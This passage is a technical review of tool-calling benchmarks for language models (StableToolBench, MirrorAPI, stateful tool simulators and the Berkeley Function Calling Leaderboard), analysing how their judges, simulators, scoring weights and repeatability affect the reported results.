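| I2 (several tools, one category) | 400 | 230 | 58% |
| I3 (several tools, one collection) | 100 | 61 | 61% |
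| Total | 1,100 | 765 | 70% |

The filter removed multi-tool tasks at about twice the rate of single-tool tasks, probably because ChatGPT had more chances to leave something out when it combined several tools. As a result, the remaining test has a larger share of single-tool tasks than ToolBench had.

The three models judged whether each task was solvable by reading the request, without trying to carry it out. When people checked 100 of these verdicts, Gemini Pro was right 82 percent of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 80 percent and Claude 2 71 percent. If the models made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 87 percent of the time. They probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make the vote less accurate. When Du and colleagues reviewed tasks by hand, they kept only 632. Their criteria were somewhat different, but the comparison suggests that some unsolvable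 tasks remain among the 765.

*CodeTool* (2025), which presents a way for models to call tools by writing code, removed more tasks because some APIs in StableToolBench expected parameters that did not match their documentation, and because some correct calls failed when the cache had no response for them. A perfect score on the benchmark may therefore be impossible.

Even so, a fixed task list with mistakes is much better than one that changes between attempts. An impossible task left on the fixed list lowers every model's score, whereas under ToolEval the same task could count as an automatic pass for one model and a failure for another.

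### How the two scores work

The solvable pass rate, or SoPR, is the share of solvable tasks that the judge marks as solved, with half credit for answers it is unsure about:

SoPR = (solved + 0.5 × unsure) / number of solvable tasks

If a model solves 30 of the 61 tasks in I3 and the judge labels another 5 unsure, its SoPR for that group is (30 + 2.5) / 61, or 53 percent. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six group scores, so one task in I3 counts about 2.7 times as much as one in I1-Inst., which has 163 tasks.

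The paper lists the labels as solved, unsolved and unsure, and their credits as 1, 0.5 and 0 "respectively". Read literally, this gives half a point for a failure and nothing for an unclear answer, which is almost certainly a slip. According to the audit, ToolEval passed or failed unsure answers at random, which is worth half a point on average. The published scores also make little sense under the literal reading. ToolLLaMA scored 25.2 percent on I2-Inst. with ReAct, and for the score to be that low, at least about half of its answers would have to be unsure. In the audit, the judge labelled only 5 to 11 percent of answers unsure.

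The solvable win rate, or SoWR, compares each method with GPT-3.5 (0613) using ReAct. If one answer is solved and the other is unsolved, the solved one wins. Otherwise GPT-4 Turbo chooses a winner. StableToolBench judges each pair three times and takes the most frequent verdict.

The paper describes a choice between winning and losing, but *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) also allows ties and counts each as half a win. On the 124 tasks in I2-Cat., its Llama-3.1-8B had 32 wins, 62 losses and 30 ties, for a win rate of 38 percent with half credit for ties and 26 percent without it.

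### How accurate the judge is

The team had three people label a sample of the judges' decisions, and counted how often each judge was right.

| Judge | Is the task solvable? (100 cases) | Does the answer solve it? (50 cases) | Which answer is better? (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 74% | 78% |

GPT-4 Turbo is clearly better than GPT-3.5 at comparing answers, where GPT-3.5 did little better than random guessing. The evidence that it is also better at judging a single answer, which determines SoPR, is much weaker. The difference between 74 and 68 percent is three answers out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

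Qin and colleagues had reported much higher agreement between people and a GPT-3.5 judge, at 87.1 percent for passes and 80.3 percent for comparisons. With 50 cases, the margins of error are about 13 or 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The two teams judged different answers and defined a pass differently, since a pass in ToolLLM could also mean that the tools had failed. Agreement with people in one experiment is a poor guide to how the same kind of judge will perform in another.

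A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time also makes models look more alike. Suppose it gets 26 percent of solved answers and 26 percent of unsolved answers wrong, and is never unsure. If a model really solves a share t of the tasks, the judge will report:

0.74t + 0.26(1 − t) = 0.26 + 0.48t

A model that solves 60 percent of tasks would score about 55, and one that solves 40 percent would score about 45. A real difference of 20 points would shrink to less than 10. More tasks would reduce the random error but would not restore the difference.

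GPT-4 Turbo helps choose the benchmark's tasks, simulates the APIs, judges the answers and is one of the models under test. This overlap could favour it, for example if it rates responses or answers in its own style more highly. The human check was too small to determine whether the overlap does favour it.

### The scores of February and May 2024

The team ran the stability tests in February 2024, with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For the main results, they used a newer version, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, to judge the answers in May. A copy of the *StableToolBench* documentation still has the February figures for ToolLLaMA, and the other February figures are both there and in the paper.

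| Model and method | SoPR, February | SoPR, May | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFSDT | 73.2% | 60.6% | −12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106), DFSDT | 69.9% | 62.2% | −7.7 |
| GPT-4 (0613), DFSDT | 69.7% | 58.5% | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613), DFSDT | 68.1% | 63.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReAct | 60.8% | 53.1% | −7.7 |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 58.7% | 46.6% | −12.1 |
| GPT-4 (0613), ReAct | 55.4% | 48.2% | −7.2 |
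| GPT-3.5 (1106), ReAct | 52.1% | 48.8% | −3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613), ReAct | 49.1% | 46.6% | −2.5 |
| ToolLLaMA, ReAct | 38.9% | 33.9% | −5.0 |

Every score fell, but some fell five times as far as others, so the rankings changed. GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT dropped from first place to third, and the oldest GPT-3.5 model with DFSDT rose from fourth to first.

The new judge is the most likely cause, although the paper does not isolate one. According to the documentation, the model runs behind the May scores also date from February, so the models and APIs had little time to change. Different February runs might explain some of the change in scores, but changing the simulator's version and temperature never moved a score by more than about four points. The team also wrote in June that it had replaced the preview judge because that judge "may produce unstable evaluations". A clean test would give both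 judges the same stored answers and have people check the answers on which the judges disagree.

StableToolBench's claim of stability holds for its tools but not for the whole benchmark. Disabling half the tools changed scores by less than two points, while a drop of as much as 12.6 points probably came from a change of judge. The judge could still affect scores in this way, because the sample commands in a March 2025 copy of the documentation still select the preview model as the judge.

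The May ranking is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at using tools. With DFSDT, the four GPT models' pass rates are within 4.5 points of one another, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them is about 5 points. The order is also different on SoWR, where GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT won 70.2 percent of its comparisons and the GPT-3.5 model that led on SoPR won 64.7 percent. The paper's summary that GPT-4 models generally outperform GPT-3.5 models fits the win rates and the ReAct scores, but not the pass rates with DFSDT.

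DFSDT still outperformed ReAct after the judge changed. In the audit, nearly all of DFSDT's advantage on I1-Inst. could have come from tasks that counted as automatic passes. SoPR has no automatic passes, yet in May DFSDT still scored between 7.5 and 16.4 points higher than ReAct for the four GPT models. This is better evidence that the search helps, at least with a simulator that almost always returns something useful. The win rates are less favourable, since GPT-4 Turbo won slightly fewer comparisons with DFSDT than with ReAct.

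The May scores also help measure the effect of the fault in ToolLLaMA's code that the team corrected in September. Under the same judge, the correction raised ToolLLaMA's score on I1-Inst. with DFSDT by 16.5 points, from 44.5 to 61.0 percent. ToolLLaMA gained only about seven points relative to GPT-3.5 between the February and September scores, but that comparison is less reliable because the judge changed in between. The faulty code could therefore explain most of the 23 points that ToolLLaMA lost when the team reran ToolBench.

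### Different tests under the same name

Researchers using StableToolBench have continued to change parts of it. *CodeTool* rewrote the judge's instructions so that a partly complete answer counts as unsure, and found this more stable. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares data formats for tool calls, used GPT-4 to judge some models and a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the rest. Each model kept the same judge throughout, so its scores can be compared across formats, but scores for models with different judges aren't comparable. *From Relevance to Validity* tested four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with another version of GPT-5.6 as the judge. It describes the results as tests of virtual APIs, not of live services.

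The original team also changed StableToolBench, partly because its server depended on a closed model that OpenAI could update at any time. In 2025, Guo and colleagues introduced a simulator they had trained themselves and made GPT-4o the judge. Under that setup, ToolLLaMA with DFSDT had a solvable pass rate of 22.9 percent, compared with 54.6 percent in September 2024.

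## MirrorAPI: training a model to imitate real APIs

StableToolBench's simulator depended on a closed model and had to work out most of an API's behaviour from its documentation. As Guo and colleagues point out, documentation can't capture all the logic of the system behind an API. For MirrorAPI, they recorded how thousands of real APIs responded to calls and trained an open model to produce similar responses. Researchers can download this model and keep it unchanged, so they can all run the benchmark with the same simulator.

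### Collecting real calls

The team gathered tools and documentation from RapidAPI and made test calls to find the APIs that worked. Requests that language models wrote from the documentation alone were simple and similar to each other. The team therefore had a model first invent a situation in which someone would need the API, then write a request to fit it. In one example, someone making a maths video for children needs to know which languages a text-to-speech API supports.

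The team then removed most failed calls from the recorded responses, but kept about 10,000 that had failed because of missing or incorrect parameters, so that the model would learn to reject bad requests. They also used GPT-4o to remove responses that did not match the documentation. This made the data cleaner, but it also removed some odd behaviour that the model could have learned only from real calls. To enlarge the dataset, they had GPT-4o write extra pairs of requests and responses, using ten real pairs as examples each time. The paper doesn't give the number of synthetic pairs.

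The training set has 95,272 pairs from 7,437 APIs, or about 13 per API. For 44,440 of the pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview explained how the API probably worked. The model was given the real response but had to avoid revealing specific information from it. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on both kinds of data, so the fine-tuned model can either respond directly or write an explanation first. It responds directly by default because this worked slightly better.

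### How closely the responses match

The team tested MirrorAPI on 300 calls to APIs from its training set and 300 calls to APIs it had never seen. They compared each simulated response with the real one using BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the simulated response that also occur in the real one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. B lowers the score of a response that is too short. The paper multiplies the result by 100.

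The second measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two responses. For the third, GPT-4o scores the simulated response from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the documentation and the request.

| Test calls | BLEU: GPT-4o | BLEU: MirrorAPI | Similarity: GPT-4o | Similarity: MirrorAPI | Rating: GPT-4o | Rating: MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen APIs, many training examples | 10.0 | 74.2 | 55.8 | 88.7 | 4.58 | 8.76 |
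| Seen APIs, medium number | 12.4 | 80.0 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 4.76 | 8.63 |
| Seen APIs, few examples | 14.8 | 86.3 | 52.8 | 94.2 | 3.92 | 8.74 |
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 35.6 | 63.1 | 69.9 | 5.93 | 6.86 |
| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 89.9 | 36.0 | 94.1 | 2.06 | 8.28 |

A response can get a high BLEU score and still be wrong. Suppose the real API returns "The flight departs from gate 12 at 18:40 on Friday" and the simulator writes 09:15 instead of 18:40. Nine of the ten words match, as do seven of the nine two-word sequences, five of the eight three-word sequences and four of the seven four-word sequences. The score is 71, even though the departure time is wrong. A correct response can also score close to zero if it gives the same facts in a different layout.

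Embedding similarity is more tolerant of wording, but it can also miss a wrong time, since two responses about the same flight have nearly the same topic. Neither measure suits data that changes, because a weather API called twice, a week apart, would probably return responses that don't match. The paper doesn't report how closely a real API's responses to repeated calls match each other. A BLEU score of 35.6 therefore doesn't mean that about a third of the responses were right.

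On successful calls to unseen APIs, MirrorAPI leads GPT-4o by 22 points on BLEU but only 7 on embedding similarity. The scales are not directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that MirrorAPI's training carries over to new APIs largely by teaching it the usual format of RapidAPI responses. The documentation lists an API's parameters but may not list the fields it returns, so a model without this training has to guess them. When GPT-4o rated the responses to these calls, o1-preview scored 7.67 without any special training, while MirrorAPI scored 6.86.

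Among the seen APIs, those with the fewest training examples scored highest. They may include many APIs with no parameters, such as one that lists supported languages. Such an API has only one possible request and may always return the same list, which a model can memorise.

MirrorAPI's improvement is clearest on failed calls. GPT-4o's rating of 2.06 suggests that it often treated invalid requests as valid, much as StableToolBench's simulator was prompted to do. MirrorAPI usually returned something close to the real error message. It can detect a missing date from the request alone, but it can't determine whether a plausible flight number is real.

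Models trained on simulated responses can also do worse when the simulator is unfamiliar with the tool. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a 1.5-billion-parameter simulator and used it to train other models. For web search, which resembled tools the simulator knew, a model trained on simulated results scored 0.417, against 0.424 with real search. For a document retrieval tool that the team had kept out of the simulator's training, accuracy rose to 0.34 and then collapsed, while training with the real tool reached about 0.40. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulating errors, even though they had given the simulator the correct answers to work from.

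### Do models score the same as with real tools?

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models would get similar scores with real and simulated APIs. Many of the real APIs in StableToolBench's own tasks no longer worked, so they had GPT-4o write new queries, each for two to five APIs. They removed unsolvable queries and those for which an API failed during trial runs, leaving 158.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA attempted these queries with the real APIs and with simulations of them by GPT-4o and MirrorAPI. Each model used both ReAct and DFS, the search method that ToolLLM calls DFSDT. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs for every model and method, while scores with GPT-4o's simulation were significantly lower.

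This is the best evidence for MirrorAPI as a benchmark environment because it compares scores, which are what matter for a benchmark. However, the team drew the queries' APIs from its whole collection, nearly all of which was in the training set, so the result provides little evidence about unseen APIs. The test could also miss moderate differences, since with 158 queries a single score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

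Scores were low with GPT-4o's simulation, even though simulated responses had passed for real in the earlier human test. The annotators in that test judged single responses, not whole tasks. A simulated hotel search could return realistic names and prices but leave out the hotel ID that the model needs for its next call. The human test also used a different simulator, GPT-4 Turbo with examples of real calls. The paper doesn't establish why GPT-4o's simulation lowered scores, but the two results show that people's impressions of single responses are a poor substitute for running whole tasks.

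### StableToolBench with MirrorAPI-Cache

For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues trained MirrorAPI further on about 110,000 calls from the benchmark's cache and named the result MirrorAPI-Cache. On 200 held-out calls, BLEU rose from 27.1 to 84.9, so the general model had not been good enough for the benchmark's own APIs. They describe the cached calls as real, but the original cache stored real and simulated responses together, and the paper doesn't explain how they separated the two.

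They introduced a second score, final answer completeness (FAC), which is the share of tasks for which the final answer addresses every part of the request. A Llama model with eight billion parameters judges the answers. The team trained it on 3,714 answers labelled by OpenAI models, and its input is only the request and the final answer, not the API calls. Its labels matched those of each of two human annotators on 88.3 percent of 77 answers. Those 77 came from the same 3,714, and the team doesn't say whether it kept them out of the training data.

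The OpenAI models that did the labelling had instructions to ignore factual accuracy unless an answer contained a severe error that conflicted with common knowledge. An answer that gives 11:30 as the new time of the dentist appointment would probably pass even if the model never moved the appointment. FAC therefore measures how complete an answer looks, and should accompany a check of what the model did.

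The table gives the scores with MirrorAPI-Cache. GPT-4o judged the solvable pass rate (SoPR). Most of the published SoPR averages do not match the six group scores published with them, so the table shows both the published averages and the averages recalculated from those scores.

| Model and method | SoPR, published average | SoPR, average of the six groups | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, ReAct | 22.8% | 23.6% | 37.9% |
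| ToolLLaMA, DFS | 22.9% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, ReAct | 25.9% | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, DFS | 26.4% | 28.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 32.0% | 32.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o, DFS | 30.9% | 32.3% | 45.3% |

Search added less than one point to each model's SoPR, judging by the group scores. Guo and colleagues had expected a larger gain. They suggest that search helped little because fewer APIs fail in the simulated environment, so a model has less reason to go back and try another.

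This can't be the whole explanation, because StableToolBench's earlier simulator also hid failures, and search still raised the GPT models' scores there by 7.5 to 16.4 points. The new judge may be another reason. When GPT-4o judged old runs that the ToolBench team had released, in which many live tools had failed, search gained only 3.5 points for GPT-4 and less than one for ToolLLaMA. A clean test would run the same models with both simulators and use one judge for all the answers.

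Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not simulate connection failures, which tool-using models need to handle. They suggest adding failures by hand or through the simulator's prompt. If the same calls failed for every model, the test would stay repeatable and could again measure how well models recover.

### Can a simulator remember a booking?

Like StableToolBench's first simulator, MirrorAPI has no access to earlier calls. If a model books a hotel room and then lists the user's bookings, the new booking may be missing.

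One remedy is to show the simulator what happened earlier. The simulator in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) has no database, but it receives recent calls and responses for the app in use. Each app has a separate history, which keeps prompts short, but a payment made in a banking app would not appear in the history of the shop that should receive it.

In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model keep a short written summary of the task's state. If the summary lists three apples in the cart and a call removes one, the model changes the number to two. They tested this indirectly by showing a model judge the same solutions with real and with simulated tool responses. The judge accepted 96.7 percent of the solutions that the official grader had passed when the responses were real, and 91.3 percent when they were simulated. It rejected 87.5 percent of failed solutions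 in both cases. Simulation therefore led the judge to reject more correct solutions, but the test didn't check the summaries themselves.

A simulator also needs the starting state. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) write facts about that state, such as an account's balance, into each scenario, along with the expected final state. After every call, a model infers the current state from the full history, because updating it one step at a time could let errors build up. A judge found tool responses with unsupported information in 1.33 percent of runs. The rate rose steadily as the team removed facts from the scenarios, so the low figure depends on scenarios that include the facts the simulator needs. The figure also leaves out changes that the simulator failed to make.

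The best way to check a simulator is to compare it with tools that run as ordinary code. *SynthTools*, by Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), generates tens of thousands of fictional tools and has a language model simulate them, using data on the current state. A flight-booking tool, for example, should return "no seat available" if the data show a full flight. On 161 calls to tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are programs, the simulator matched the programs' results 151 times (94 percent). Most mismatches came from details such as whether a tool checks the user's login before or after the parameters.

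On a larger set of deliberately difficult calls to SynthTools' own tools, a model judge rated 86 percent of the simulator's responses correct. (Another table in the paper gives 94 percent for what appears to be the same kind of test.) In 58 percent of the errors, the simulator rejected a valid call. Castellani and colleagues consider this the less harmful kind of error because they can generate the response again when making training data. It would be more harmful in a benchmark, where a model could fail a task after making the right call.

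*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) obtained much lower scores by checking the stored data as well as the response. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the complete data before a call, the call and the tool's code. The models had to write the response and list every change to the data. This is easier than tracking a booking over a long task, because the current state is always in the prompt and one mistake can't affect the next call.

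The models left the data correct at least 99 percent of the time when a call should have changed nothing, but got the resulting data exactly right only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it should have changed something. The range was 36 to 72 percent for calls with a single change and 0 to 4 percent for calls with five. For four of the models, the response exactly matched the real one in at least half of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so a simulator can confirm a booking correctly and still record it wrongly.

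These scores make simulators look somewhat worse than they are. A call counts as failed if even one field is wrong, including a log entry that no later call will read. Some fields, such as the exact time the program ran, are impossible to predict. But such fields occur in only 28 percent of GPT-5.4's failures on calls with three or more changes. Counting all of those failures as correct would raise its score from 19 to 42 percent. The main results are also for models with reasoning turned off, so they may understate what a simulator could do with more time to work through the code.

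The 94 percent in SynthTools and the 10 to 23 percent in EnvSimBench are therefore compatible, because writing "booking confirmed" is much easier than updating every record that a booking affects. A simulator that updates records poorly might still be adequate for a benchmark that grades by what the tools return, but not for one that checks the final state, because there the records determine the grade. A database with ordinary code is the safer choice for final-state checks.

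How much these errors matter also depends on what the simulator is used for. StableToolBench argued that a simulator used for testing doesn't have to imitate real tools exactly. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, say the same of training, as long as the responses are reasonable and consistent. They used a free model with eight billion parameters to simulate the tools, and the models they trained this way outperformed, in most cases, methods that needed annotated data or expensive commercial models.

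In ToolEmu (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues had earlier used a language model to simulate tools so that they could look for dangerous actions by agents without real consequences. For instance, an agent could try to send money to the wrong person without any money moving. Invented details matter less in this setting, because a person can review each incident and discard those that could not happen with a real tool. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and many models, nobody is likely to review every response.

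## The Berkeley leaderboard: from matching code to checking state

A simulator has to produce a believable response to every call. *Gorilla* (2023), by Patil, Zhang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had avoided that problem by grading calls without running them. Its benchmark, APIBench, covers 1,645 APIs from three online collections of machine-learning models: Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Hugging Face. An "API" here is a line of code that loads a particular model. If a user wants to caption photographs, the tested model has to write the line that loads a suitable captioning model. The grader parses this line into an abstract syntax tree and compares it with the APIs in the collection.

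The group also trained its own model, Gorilla, and tested it with and without documentation in the prompt.

| What Gorilla received | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 59.1% | 71.7% | 83.8% |
| Documentation found by BM25 (shared words) | 40.3% | 17.0% | 41.9% |
| Documentation found by GPT-Index | 61.8% | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| The correct documentation | 67.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% |

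The correct documentation improved results on all three collections, but a poor search was often worse than no search, because the model followed whatever documentation it received. The grader also distinguishes invented APIs from real but unsuitable ones. On Torch Hub, when given only the request, Gorilla invented an API in 7 percent of its calls and chose the wrong one in 34 percent. Its Hugging Face scores are not directly comparable with those of other models, which only had to name the correct domain. They were given this easier test because the dataset covered only part of the site.

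### One call through an AST matcher

The group's next benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), applies the same idea to functions of any kind. Suppose a user asks for a half-hour dentist appointment on 12 March 2026. The model has a function `create_event` with a title, a date, a whole number of minutes and an optional reminder. The answer key lists the permitted values for each parameter:

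- `title`: "dentist" or "dentist appointment"
- `date`: "2026-03-12"
- `minutes`: 30
- `reminder`: false, or left out

| The model's call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `create_event(title="dentist", date="2026-03-12", minutes=30)` | Pass | The model may leave out the reminder |
| `create_event(minutes=30, date="2026-03-12", title="dentist appointment")` | Pass | The order doesn't matter, and the key permits this title |
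| `create_event(title="dentist", date="2026-03-12", minutes="30")` | Fail | "30" in quotation marks is text, not a whole number |
| `create_event(title="teeth check-up", date="2026-03-12", minutes=30)` | Fail | The key doesn't list this title |

The last call would work in a real calendar. The third might too, since many programs convert "30" to a number. AST matching can also be too lenient, giving full marks to a call that fits an outdated tool description even if the service would now reject it. But AST matching lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions, as Patil and colleagues point out.

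### Four versions

The project, also called Gorilla, opened the leaderboard on 26 February 2024. Version 1 tests whether a model can make one call, choose between several functions, make several calls at once, or combine the last two. It also tests whether a model can refrain from calling a function. In one task, the user wants the area of a triangle, but the only function available calculates body mass index. Most of the tasks are in Python, with smaller sets in Java and JavaScript. For a smaller group of tasks, the benchmark ran the model's calls, some of them against real web services.

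Version 2, from August 2024, added 2,251 tasks with functions and requests that companies and individual users had contributed. The project calls these tasks "live", which BFCL's *Specifying Test Categories* defines as user-contributed. The grader checks their calls by AST matching, like most of the others. *Notation Matters* left them out for repeatability, mistakenly treating them as dependent on real public APIs.

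Version 3 followed in September 2024 with multi-turn conversations in which calls change the data of simulated services. Version 4, announced in July 2025, added tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity (how much a model's accuracy depends on the format of the prompt and the calls). The memory tests use the same 155 questions with each of three kinds of storage.

EvalScope is a library that runs the benchmark. Its documentation, *BFCL-v4*, lists 5,106 tasks and gives the weight of each part in the overall score.

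| Part of version 4 | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn calls written for the benchmark | 1,150 | 10% |
| Single-turn calls contributed by users | 1,351 | 10% |
| Requests that no available function can serve | 1,124 | 10% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 800 | 30% |
| Web search (200) and memory (465) | 665 | 40% |

The other 16 tasks, which test whether a model makes a call when it should, don't count towards the score, and neither does format sensitivity. Single calls graded by AST matching make up almost half of the tasks but only a fifth of the score. If web search and memory each get half of their combined 40 percent of the score, one web-search task counts as much as 13 or 14 user-contributed calls.

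### Credit for doing nothing

The tasks with no suitable function caused a scoring problem, which HuanzhiMao, in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, raised on behalf of the maintainers. A weak model that ignores the formatting instructions produces output that the software can't read as a call. On these tasks, such output looks the same as deliberately making no call, so the model scores almost 100 percent. Version 2 weighted every task equally in the overall score, and HuanzhiMao estimated that such a model would get at least half of the points. By the counts in the same post, the share is 39 percent (875 of 2,251 tasks), which is still far too high for a model that can't call a function.

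*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives an example of a model that learned to call functions but then also called them when it shouldn't. Before the training, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model for proving theorems, got 10.75 percent of simple Python calls right, and 95.8 and 95.1 percent on the two sets of requests that no function can serve. After further training on 100 examples of tool use, it got 93.5 percent of the simple calls right, but only 21.7 and 20.3 percent on those two sets.

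In version 4 these tasks carry a tenth of the overall score, so the untrained prover would get about 9.5 points for being unable to make calls. That is much better than 39, but the maintainers could reduce it further by giving credit for not making a call only to models that also make one when it is needed. The 16 unscored tasks, of which the prover got only one right, could serve as that check if there were more of them.

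### Why the executed calls disappeared

For its executed tasks, version 1 ran the model's call and compared the result with that of a reference call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* gives the example of a die that shows a six 60 percent of the time, where the user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013. A model could instead count the rolls that are not sixes and write `k=15, p=0.4`. The probability is the same, so comparing results would accept this call unless rounding changed the last digits, while AST matching against the reference would reject it.

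Other executed tasks needed outside services. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* lists the four access keys users had to obtain for an exchange-rate service, a film database, a geocoding service and RapidAPI, the marketplace behind ToolBench. An optional check in the benchmark's software flagged any service that failed to respond as expected, but the test continued anyway.

The change log shows the upkeep this required. The January 2025 release notes list new reference answers for the tasks that called web services, and a change that skipped the executed categories for users without API keys (Gorilla, 2025). The July notes list "Retire Executable Categories from Leaderboard" (Gorilla, 2025).

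The notes give no reason for the retirement. Unstable services are a likely reason, given the repairs and the four keys, but they can't be the whole explanation because the dice question needs no outside service. The maintainers may have found it simpler to drop all the executed categories than to separate out the local tasks. The retired categories probably held only about 310 tasks, since *LoopTool* (2025), which presents a training method, counts 3,951 single-turn tasks in version 3, and version 4 has 3,641. Inspect Evals still uses one of the retired categories, which is the only part of BFCL its version supports.

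Live services returned almost at once. The web-search tasks in version 4 send the model's queries to SerpAPI, a paid search service, according to the benchmark's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Two models tested months apart may therefore get different pages. Users can switch to another search service by editing one function, which makes the test easier to run but adds another difference between runs.

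The cost of an API key also affects the scores. *TOUMAII* (2026), a study of training data for tool calls, excluded web search because of the external API. When the benchmark's software calculates the overall score, it counts skipped categories as zero. If web search is worth 20 percent, a team without a key can lose up to 20 points for reasons unrelated to its model. It is therefore safer to compare category scores than overall scores.

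### Checking the data after every turn

The multi-turn tasks also run every call, but on services the project wrote itself, including a file system, a travel agency and the controls of a car. The model continues from the results of its own calls, whereas in API-Bank each graded call starts from the annotated history.

At the end of each turn, the grader compares the data in the services with the data that the reference calls would have left. This catches wrong actions that the model later reverses, such as booking the wrong flight and cancelling it in the next turn, which a single check at the end of the task would miss. However, the model gets no credit for correcting a mistake in a later turn.

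Lookups leave the data unchanged, so BFCL adds a response check for them. The model's calls must return every result that the reference calls return, though the model may also make extra lookups. Neither check covers what the model tells the user, so a model could find a flight for $300, report a price of $500 and still pass.

According to *PROOF-Gen* (2026), the grader also fails any turn that has reference calls if the model makes none that the software can read, whatever the model writes. A model that asks "Do you want a window seat?" before booking therefore fails, even if a human assistant would have asked the same thing. The user's messages are written in advance, so nobody would answer the question.

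The 800 conversations fall into four groups of 200, one of which is the ordinary version. In the other three, respectively, a function is missing, the user leaves out a necessary detail, or the conversation contains a large amount of extra text. Missing functions were the hardest for the two small models in *PROOF-Gen*. Before training, Gemma 4 E4B passed none of the 60 test conversations of this kind, and a Qwen model with four billion parameters passed 11.7 percent. Training raised their pass rates to 15.6 and 31.7 percent, respectively.

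Even with fixed tools and a fixed grader, a model can get different results on the same tasks. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a study of the multi-turn tasks, ran open models twice under conditions that turned out to make no difference. Depending on the model, between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The study traces this to the software that runs the models, which handles many requests together and doesn't always produce the same text. The most variable model, Qwen3-8B, reasons before every call, and small differences can grow as the reasoning gets longer.

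Most of these changes cancel out in the average. If each of the 147 was equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two total scores would usually stay within about 3 points:

1.96 × √147 / 800 ≈ 0.03

The repeated runs in *PROOF-Gen* fit this. Their overall scores on 240 conversations varied by at most 1.6 points, so a gain of one or two points between two versions of a model is weak evidence of progress, even though the tools behaved identically in both evaluations.

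### Does a good AST score predict working calls?

Salesforce's *BFCL Audio Benchmark*, which extends the leaderboard to speech, describes AST matching as "still the gold standard" for calls that a model makes without examples. The best test of that claim would be to grade the same calls by AST matching and by execution, then count the disagreements. Tasks like the dice question suit this test because they run locally and have a reference call.

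The published category scores are a less direct test, since they show whether models that write correct single calls also succeed when the calls run in sequence. The table compares Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, with the theorem prover before and after training on different numbers of examples.

| Model | Simple Python calls (AST) | Ordinary multi-turn conversations (executed) |
|---|---|---|
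| Qwen3-32B | 95.75% | 63.5% |
| Goedel-Prover, 100 examples | 93.5% | 17.5% |
| Goedel-Prover, 1,000 examples | 92.0% | 27.5% |
| Goedel-Prover, 18,000 examples | 91.0% | 9.5% |
| Goedel-Prover, 120,000 examples | 83.75% | 2.0% |
| Goedel-Prover, no extra training | 10.75% | 0.0% |

The first four models are within five points of each other on single calls, but their multi-turn scores range from 9.5 to 63.5 percent. A very low AST score predicts failure, since a model that can't write one call can't complete a conversation, but a high score is a weak predictor of multi-turn success. This is partly because the conversations are harder. The model has to remember earlier results, work out the order of the calls and notice what is missing. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often AST matching misjudges a call. It is still the more important gap for anyone choosing a model to carry out tasks,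 and single-call scores alone would hide it.

### What still separates models

Models of very different sizes now get similar scores on single calls. In *TOUMAII*, IBM's Granite 4.1, with three billion parameters, scored 87.0 percent on the calls written for the benchmark. Qwen3-32B, about ten times as large, scores 89.4 percent if the four kinds of call are weighted equally. The gap is much wider in multi-turn conversations. Granite averaged 23.0 percent over the four groups, while Qwen3-32B passed 63.5 percent of ordinary conversations, 50.0 percent of those with a missing function and 38.5 percent of those with a missing detail.

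Patil and colleagues reported the same division among the leading models of 2025, which did very well on single calls but had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions about when to act. This division explains the change in weights. Qwen3-32B already gets 96 percent of the simple Python calls right, so the remaining errors on that part may reflect the answer key as much as the model. Only the 1,465 multi-turn, memory and web-search tasks can usefully separate the strongest models of late 2026, and the web-search tasks are the hardest to repeat.

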